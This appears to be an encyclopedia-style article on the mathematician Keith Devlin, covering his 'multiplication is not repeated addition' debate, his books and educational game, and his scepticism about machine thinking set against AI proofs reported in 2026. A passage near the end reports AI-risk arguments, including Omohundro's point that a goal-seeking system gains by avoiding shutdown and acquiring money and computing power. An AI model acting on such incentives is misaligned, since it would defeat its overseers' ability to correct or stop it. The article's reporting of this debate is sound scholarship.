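Repeated addition can explain 3 × 5 as 5 + 5 + 5, but it can't explain ½ × ⅓ or π × √2, because nobody can add up half a copy of a number in the same way. Children who learn this explanation must replace it when they reach fractions, and Devlin thinks such changes persuade them that mathematics is a set of arbitrary rules. He wants teachers to present addition and multiplication from the start as two different things one can do with numbers, illustrating addition by combining collections and multiplication by scaling a quantity up or down. Pupils can then discover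 for themselves that multiplication is a quick way to do repeated addition. Devlin compares the two operations to cycling and driving to his office, which are different activities even though they take him about the same time.

His model is the axiomatic treatment of numbers that mathematicians adopted around 1900. They stopped asking what numbers and operations are, and instead listed the laws that addition and multiplication obey. The link between the two operations follows from those laws:

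3 × a = (1 + 1 + 1) × a = a + a + a

The last step uses the distributive law and works for any number a, but the multiplier must be a positive whole number. Devlin concludes that repeated addition is a consequence of the laws, not a definition of multiplication.

For whole numbers, however, multiplication can also be defined as repeated addition. Giuseppe Peano's arithmetic, as logicians now present it, defines multiplication by the rules a × 0 = 0 and a × (b + 1) = (a × b) + a, the second of which adds another a at each step. Devlin replied that Peano's axioms show how to construct the whole numbers from logic, not how to work with them. Some critics added that mathematicians treat two functions as the same if they always give the same result. He called this a red herring, because what matters in school is how children understand and perform the operations.

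That answer turns a claim about mathematics into one about psychology. In *2010 POSTS* (2010), Devlin repeats that multiplication is not repeated addition even for positive whole numbers, since different procedures can give the same answer. This is reasonable as a statement about how people think, but the two are the same function on the whole numbers, so calling the usual lesson "just plain wrong" cannot settle the matter. Fractions don't have to look like a change of rules either. If the familiar laws are to hold, ⅔ × a must be the number that gives 2 × a when tripled, so whole-number multiplication already determines the answer.

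Devlin sorted the bloggers' objections into six kinds and thought three deserved no reply: that schools had always taught it this way, that the writer had learned it this way without harm, and that most people need only positive whole numbers. He answered the other three mainly by quoting research.

- **Teachers can correct the idea later.** Devlin replied that the first explanation of a concept tends to stick. He cited Mike Askew and Margaret Brown, whose review of British research linked repeated addition to the mistaken belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.
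- **There is no other way to teach it.** The psychologists Terezinha Nunes and Peter Bryant had described three kinds of situation that teachers could use. One is correspondence, as when every car has four wheels. In the others, two quantities vary together, or people share and split things.
- **Teachers do not really teach it that way.** When Ann Dowker of Oxford asked 38 educated adults to define whole-number multiplication, all but a few, who gave empty answers, said it was repeated addition.

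His best evidence was an experiment by Jee-Hyun Park and Nunes, published in 2001. They worked with children from two English primary schools, aged six and a half on average, who had not yet studied multiplication. They randomly assigned each child to lessons based on either repeated addition or correspondence. Both groups improved, but the correspondence group did better on multiplication problems afterwards, even when the researchers allowed for earlier scores. The result supports introducing multiplication through correspondence, whereas Devlin emphasised scaling. It also does not show whether early lessons cause the difficulties he saw in university calculus classes. For that claim, he relied on his own experience as a teacher.

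Devlin said the experts essentially agreed, but the passages he quoted are more cautious. Nunes and Bryant write that the continuities between addition and multiplication matter as much as the differences. Askew and Brown call the evidence for alternative methods limited, and their warning concerns children who understand multiplication *only* as repeated addition. The blog post *Does This Mean That The Phone Company Did Kill Kennedy?* (2008) raises the same distinction. Devlin came close to accepting it at the end of his third column, where he allowed that the aim might be to avoid leaving children believing that multiplication and repeated addition are the same. The research supports that aim well but gives much less support to a ban on the phrase.

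The public response was large and, according to QED Cat's *Multiple Problems*, mostly angry. Some bloggers sided with Devlin. *Multiplication vs. addition once more* (2008), by a homeschooling blogger, accepted the research findings as he had presented them. Another blog post, *Multiplication is not repeated addition* (2009), called him "a tease and a provocateur" for disclaiming any expertise in school teaching while telling teachers what not to teach. Devlin had already admitted to teasing, which he regards as part of a columnist's job. He returned to the subject in a column in *2011 POSTS* (2011), where he says he had promised himself to leave it alone for some years. Two of the nine chapters in his 2025 collection are about multiplication.

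### Books for general readers

Devlin's general books fall into a few groups, according to what he wanted them to do.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Explain what mathematics is about | *Mathematics: The Science of Patterns* (1994), *The Language of Mathematics* (1998), *The Millennium Problems* (2002) |
| Explain where mathematical ability comes from | *The Math Gene* (2000), *The Math Instinct* (2005) |
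| Tell the history of an idea | *The Unfinished Game* (2008), *The Man of Numbers* (2011), *Finding Fibonacci* (2017) |
| Show mathematics at work | *Life by the Numbers* (1998), *The Numbers Behind NUMB3RS* (2007, with Gary Lorden) |
| Change how people learn it | *Mathematics Education for a New Era* (2011), *Introduction to Mathematical Thinking* (2012) |

Despite its title, *The Math Gene* argues that there is no special gene for mathematics and that anyone who can speak has the necessary ability. Devlin starts from what he calls "off-line" thinking, the capacity to reason about things that are not present. This requires a brain to represent objects and the relations between them, and he argues that grammar is that same structure put into words. On this account, language and off-line thinking arose together, and communication was a benefit of language rather than its cause. Mathematics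 came much later and needed no new mental ability. Mathematicians differ from other people mainly in applying the existing ability to more abstract things. They follow the relations among numbers or shapes in the way that others keep track of who has quarrelled with whom, which is why the subtitle compares numbers to gossip.

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. The men could not reliably work out who did what to whom in a simple sentence, yet they could tell a subtraction from its reverse and solve problems with brackets. This suggests that mathematics does not depend on grammar in adults. Devlin's thesis that the two abilities have a common origin could still be true if they separated later, but then studies of living brains can do little to confirm it.

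*The Math Instinct* extends the idea of natural mathematics to animals, such as desert ants that keep track of the direct route home. In her review, Shell-Gellasch (2005) objects that Devlin should have distinguished more firmly between doing mathematics and doing something that mathematics can describe. The objection is sound for the ants but not for the young Brazilian street vendors in the same book, who actually work out prices and change.

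Devlin's longest historical project concerned Leonardo of Pisa, better known as Fibonacci. KQED's *Finding the Real Fibonacci with Mathematician Keith Devlin* (2017) describes more than a decade of research. A few European scholars knew Hindu-Arabic numerals before 1000, and others translated Arabic arithmetic into Latin in the twelfth century, so KQED goes too far in crediting Leonardo with introducing the numerals and arithmetic to the Western world. His *Liber abbaci* of 1202 showed merchants in detail how to use the system for prices, currencies and shares of profit. In lectures that he lists in *Streaming videos/audio on the Web*, Devlin compares Leonardo with Steve Jobs, who introduced the Macintosh. That comparison is easier to defend than KQED's claim because it credits Leonardo with bringing an existing technology to ordinary users.

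But *Liber abbaci* was a huge book in Latin, and most merchants learned from much shorter ones in Italian. In *The Man of Numbers*, Devlin links the two kinds of book through the work of the historian Raffaella Franci, who argued that a manuscript of about 1290 preserves material from a shorter book by Leonardo, now lost. The historian Jens Høyrup argues instead that the manuscript's compiler took advanced problems from Leonardo to add prestige, but took the everyday arithmetic from a commercial tradition that Leonardo himself had drawn on. If Høyrup is right, Leonardo was an outstanding author in the arithmetic revolution but did not start it.

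### An online course and a video game

In autumn 2012 Devlin taught "Introduction to Mathematical Thinking" on Coursera, a platform for free university courses. The course was for people who had learned procedures at school and now needed to read precise statements and construct proofs. In the accompanying book, quoted in *Math-Frolic Interview #9*, he complains that the way schools teach mathematics is like explaining soccer by listing the manoeuvres that get the ball into the goal.

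In an interview that November, Devlin said 65,000 students had enrolled in the class. As in other free courses of the time, most of them did not finish. Software could mark the multiple-choice questions but could not judge a beginner's proof, so students graded one another's work against a set of criteria. This made it possible to set proofs for a class of that size, but the graders were still learning what a good proof was. In 2013 Devlin predicted on his blog that such courses would give way to online resources that people would use in part, as they might a textbook. A low completion rate would then matter less, but there would have to be another way to measure whether people had learned something.

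His work on games grew out of research on street vendors like those in *The Math Instinct*. In the 1980s Nunes and two colleagues posed as customers at the stalls of five children in Recife, Brazil. The children answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly, but got 37 per cent right when given similar sums on paper. Devlin concludes that written symbols stop many people from doing mathematics they are otherwise capable of, an obstacle he calls the "symbol barrier". A game can present a problem without the symbols, so he co-founded BrainQuake, where he is president, to make such games.

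In BrainQuake's *Wuzzit Trouble*, a player turns small cogs to rotate a large numbered wheel and collect the keys that free caged creatures. With cogs of three and five teeth, a player who needs to move the wheel eleven places must find whole numbers x and y such that 3x + 5y = 11. The player can solve this without seeing the equation, by turning the three-tooth cog twice and the five-tooth cog once. Three turns of the five-tooth cog move the wheel fifteen places, so the game also gives children plenty of practice in repeated addition as a use of multiplication, though not as its definition.

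Holly Pope and Charmaine Mangram tested the game in 2015 with third-grade pupils, who are about eight years old. One class played for ten minutes, three times a week, for four weeks, and a comparison class did not. The class that played improved more on a test of number sense, meaning flexibility in working with numbers. This is an encouraging result for only two hours of play. But the researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning individual children at random, so differences between the classes may explain part of the gain. The study was also too short to show whether the gain lasted or helped with written mathematics, where the symbol barrier matters.

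### Awards and present roles

Most of Devlin's awards are for communication. American mathematical societies gave him their Joint Policy Board for Mathematics Communications Award in 2001, and he received the Carl Sagan Award for Science Popularization in 2007. The Italian translations of *The Math Gene* and *The Language of Mathematics* won the Peano Prize in 2003, and the Italian translation of *The Millennium Problems* won the Pythagoras Prize in 2005. He became a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1999 and of the American Mathematical Society in 2012. In 2020, a ranking website named him the world's most influential mathematician of the previous twenty years. He wrote that he would have put many others higher, and guessed that his online activity had raised his ranking in the site's algorithm.

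At Stanford, Devlin is an emeritus mathematician, executive director emeritus of H-STAR and senior researcher emeritus at CSLI. He gave his inaugural lecture as a visiting honorary professor at the University of Southern Denmark in September 2023.

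## Devlin on whether machines think

Devlin's case for teaching mathematical thinking assumes that machines will take over calculation and leave the thinking to people. He has doubted that machines can think since early in his career, and ChatGPT did not change his mind. In March 2024 he suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be a problem that people could solve but AI could not. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis.

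### Dreyfus and the robot with paperclip eyebrows

Devlin traces his doubts to Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying rules to a store of separate facts. He argued that which facts matter depends on the situation, so a machine would need rules for picking out the relevant ones, then more rules for when to apply those rules, and so on without end. In his view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a place in a culture, so some things already matter to them.

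Many AI researchers dismissed the book, but Devlin writes that its points "rang true, and still do". The poor record of logic-based AI largely supports Dreyfus. Large language models (LLMs) are different because nobody writes their rules by hand. They are neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights, and they descend from the "parallel distributed processing" of David Rumelhart and James McClelland, which excited Devlin in the 1980s because it tried to model the brain. Dreyfus's argument about the regress of hand-written rules therefore does not count against LLMs, but his point about bodies and needs still might. Devlin's later arguments rely on that point.

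In 2015 the website Edge asked nearly 200 people what they thought about machines that think. Devlin's *Leveraging Human Intelligence* (2015) begins by saying that he knows many such machines, and they are people. He had never come across an electronic machine that thinks and saw no evidence that one was possible.

Devlin's main example is a robot he saw in a Japanese laboratory. Its head was a metal frame with a camera, two white balls with painted pupils, and two large paperclips for eyebrows. A simple program turned the eyes towards anyone who moved and raised the eyebrows when that person spoke. Devlin knew how it worked, yet throughout his visit he felt that the robot was curious and could follow what he said. His Stanford colleague Clifford Nass had shown that people cannot help attributing intelligence to a device on very slight cues.

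The story explains why people would see thought in a machine that has none, but it doesn't show which machines have none. For that, Devlin argues that we understand the things we build but are nowhere near understanding people, so it is "sheer hubris" to call a machine thinking. This argument also weakens his own position, because we can't be sure a machine lacks human thinking if we don't know what that thinking consists of.

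The essay's practical warning does not depend on that argument. Devlin was content for a robot to clean a house, book flights or drive a car, but he did not want one to sit on a jury, make a crucial decision in a hospital or control his freedom. He worried about the spread of machines that make decisions without thinking, especially in defence, health care and finance. He conceded that they often decide "much more effectively and reliably than people can", so he needs another reason to keep them off juries. The best one his essay offers is that people who mistake a decision system for a thinking one will trust it too much.

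### ChatGPT as intelligence augmentation

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Devlin admits that its fluency surprised him. In *Does AI Pose a Threat to Mathematics Education?* (2023), he compares the phrase "artificial intelligence" to "counterfeit money" rather than "red car". A red car is a car, but counterfeit money only looks like money, because it lacks the right connection to a society and its financial system. He also compares AI to his car and bicycle, which do some things better than his legs can but expose him to new risks. He benefits by using them together with his own abilities.

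A month later Devlin discussed a test by Wolfram Research, whose program Wolfram Alpha computes answers to mathematical questions. ChatGPT had scored 43 per cent on a British A-level mathematics paper alone and 96 per cent with Wolfram Alpha attached. Devlin's *When Patterns Mislead* (2023) applies the roboticist Rodney Brooks's distinction between performance and competence, arguing that the two programs together performed superbly but understood nothing. Devlin saw "no possibility" that AI, as then conceived, would become smarter than people in the ordinary sense of the word. The danger, he thought, was that societies would be fooled by an appearance of intelligence and let AI carry out, without supervision, tasks that require real intelligence.

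In July 2023 Devlin described what such systems provide as IA, for intelligence augmentation, rather than AI. In his view, the intelligence in a conversation with ChatGPT belongs to the user, who supplies the meaning and corrects many of the errors without noticing. In *ChatGPT*, he describes testing the program on his old field, set theory, by asking for the ten most influential set theorists of the previous seventy years. He agreed with six of the names, but the other four had worked too early, and the list omitted Robert Solovay, whom he considers the dominant figure of the period. When he asked why, the program apologised and then failed to list Solovay's most important results correctly. It did much better at finding books comparable to one he was planning, a list he could check on Amazon. He concluded that an LLM was useful to an expert and "a recipe for disaster" for a novice.

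That was a fair description of ChatGPT in mid-2023. But the advice depended on the program's error rate, which could fall. Devlin also limited the idea of augmentation to systems that people converse with, and set autonomous AI aside as "a whole separate topic".

### The argument of March 2024

Devlin's fullest statement is his column of March 2024. The argument runs as follows.

1. Mathematical concepts are abstractions from the physical and social world. Counting numbers, for example, began in systems of money. Later mathematicians built abstractions on top of earlier ones, so a "tower" connects even the most remote concept to the world.
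2. Students climb these towers as they learn. The meanings they attach to the concepts therefore have a basis in reality, even if they later forget about it.
3. Mathematicians make progress by seeing patterns in those meanings, driven by curiosity and a wish to understand.
4. An LLM takes in strings of symbols and puts out strings of symbols. The patterns it detects are patterns in text, and they reflect how often people have used the symbols together.
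5. Any meaning in the output therefore comes from the reader. A clock has no concept of time, but people build clocks so that they can read the time from them.
6. To apply words such as "intelligence" or "thinking" to an LLM is a category error, because it does a different kind of thing.

Devlin supports the fourth step with the linguist Emily Bender's description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", which he calls highly accurate. He also draws on a 2023 paper by the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik. They distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which requires contact with a changing world. Children do both, but Devlin says nothing in an LLM's training enables it to innovate, because the training does not aim at truth.

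The first three steps are a plausible account of how people do mathematics, but it is hard to infer from them a limit on what an LLM can do. A formal proof, in the sense Devlin used as a set theorist, is a string of symbols that a program can check without knowing what any of them means. A system that handles only symbols could therefore, in principle, prove any theorem of ZFC. Only experience can show whether it could find a long proof in a reasonable time without the grasp of meaning that guides a mathematician.

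The fourth step has also become less accurate. Since 2024 developers have trained LLMs to predict text and have also rewarded them for correct solutions to problems that a program can check. Whether or not these models understand mathematics, they are now trained to produce right answers as well as likely words.

### What later results show

Three statements in the column can be tested. Devlin wrote that problems such as the Riemann hypothesis might be solvable by humans but not by AI. He thought it possible, "though perhaps highly unlikely", that an LLM would produce an original theorem by detecting a pattern in existing mathematics. He also wrote that no AI system had passed the Turing test.

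The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½, so that they lie on a single "critical line". This amounts to a precise statement about prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is the standard estimate of it, then for some constant C and every x ≥ 2

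|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof was published as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false one. Scott Aaronson played on Bender's phrase in the title of a blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

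Devlin phrased his suggestion cautiously and admitted that nobody can prove that AI will never do something. In the same column, he correctly predicted that LLMs would soon help mathematicians with problems like this one. But the Riemann hypothesis can no longer serve as an example of a problem that people can solve and AI cannot. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years before one of them did so by working with an LLM. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

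The statement about original theorems has held up less well. Before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new result about the proportion of zeros that lie on the critical line. Earlier work had shown that at least 41.6 per cent do, and the new proof raised that lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

Many more followed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, some by AI alone and others by people with a great deal of AI help. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which can depend more on search than insight, made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI did not succeed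 mainly by finding them. Devlin had imagined that LLMs would more often act as "dating apps" that introduce mathematicians to useful papers and colleagues, which now looks far too modest.

His remark about the Turing test described the state of things in early 2024 and was not a forecast. A year later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a different result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers instructed it to play a particular kind of young person, and 36 per cent of the time without that instruction.

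This result weakens Devlin's case less than it may seem to. Jones and Bergen also included Eliza, a program from the 1960s that turns a user's sentences into questions. Judges took Eliza for the human 23 per cent of the time, but took GPT-4o, a far more capable program, for the human only 21 per cent of the time. The test evidently measures how well a program triggers the human tendency Devlin noticed in the Japanese laboratory, and is a poor guide to what the program can do.

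Devlin's own index of his columns, which runs to December 2025, lists none about AI that year. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the results of 2026, but his silence is no reason to think he has changed his mind.

### Capability without thinking

Someone could accept every result of 2026 and still agree with Devlin that LLMs do not think, because his claim is about what kind of process an LLM is, and no list of theorems can refute it. But this also limits what the claim implies about what LLMs can achieve. Devlin compares an LLM to a car, which does not walk, but a car still arrives before someone on foot. His comparison with counterfeit money helps him less, because a forged banknote loses its value once an expert discovers where it came from, while a proof's validity does not depend on its origin.

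The same point applies to arguments about the dangers of AI. In June 2023 Devlin wrote that the danger comes from people's failure to use their own intelligence, not from machines' superior intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, covered the 2015 Edge collection in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a set of excerpts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers. The piece does not mention Devlin, but several of the excerpts bear on his view.

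The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues there that the trouble comes from combining the wrong goals with an increasing ability to make decisions. Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, adds that a system can reach most goals more easily if it avoids being switched off and acquires more money and computing power. Neither argument depends on whether the system thinks, so a capable system with a badly chosen goal is just as dangerous if Devlin is right about the word "think".

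Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan hold a view closer to Devlin's. They write that before worrying about all-powerful machines, people should worry about giving machines decisions "that they don't have the intelligence to make". But they reject his premise that we understand machines because we built them. Programmers understand each step, but billions of steps together produce behaviour that nobody can work out from the program. Devlin repeated the premise in 2024, when he wrote that we know how LLMs work "down to the fine detail". We know the arithmetic in that detail but not the behaviour, as his own surprise at ChatGPT suggests.

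Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, drew a conclusion about risk from the Riemann proof. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. How widely this applies depends on how much of the world resembles mathematics, where a program can check every step. Devlin's point about contact with reality is stronger where no such check exists, as in a jury's deliberations. There it would be a claim about what machines can do, which evidence could support or undermine.

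### Whether AI still needs mathematicians

Devlin has said since the 1980s that AI should complement human intelligence rather than replace it. The Riemann proof offers some support for this view. Alpöge set the direction by adapting a method that works for a simpler version of the problem, and Claude did much of the technical work, some of it in areas that Alpöge did not know well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the work took months of human guidance and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups, followed the same pattern in December 2026, with the mathematician Carlo Pagano guiding a team of AI agents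 that did the work.

Other results needed much less human input. OpenAI released hundreds in October 2026, and Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of them came from a single prompt. In the same month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition offers up to three ways to meet it. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. Most computer scientists believed that the time any method needs must grow exponentially with n, but the new algorithm's time grows more slowly than that. Anthropic reports that a Claude model found the algorithm's core with no human input.

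Complementarity therefore describes some of the best work well, but it need not always hold. Devlin could reply that people still chose most of the problems and wanted the answers. That claim is weaker than the one he made in 2024, when he headed part of his column "Why LLMs (and AI in general) will not replace human mathematicians" and argued from what LLMs cannot do.

A better defence starts from the purpose of mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but called solutions a proxy for understanding, the real goal. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who thinks AI is already resolving major questions by itself, argues in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that the profession should reorganise itself around deepening human understanding. This emphasis on understanding fits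 the third step of Devlin's argument, that mathematicians want to understand the world and one another, and it would give them a reason to continue even if machines became better at every kind of proof.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, proposing that nothing should count as a proof unless people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. Their proposal has the same weakness as Devlin's argument about "thinking". Even if we reserve the word "proof" for what people understand, the Lean code still establishes that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can rely on it in their own work.

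The code does leave much to explain. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and began a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the result to thirteen statements in classical terms and does not yet fully prove any of them. He is writing it with the help of three AI systems. This is much like the intelligence augmentation Devlin described, in which an expert uses LLMs on a subject he knows well enough to catch their mistakes.
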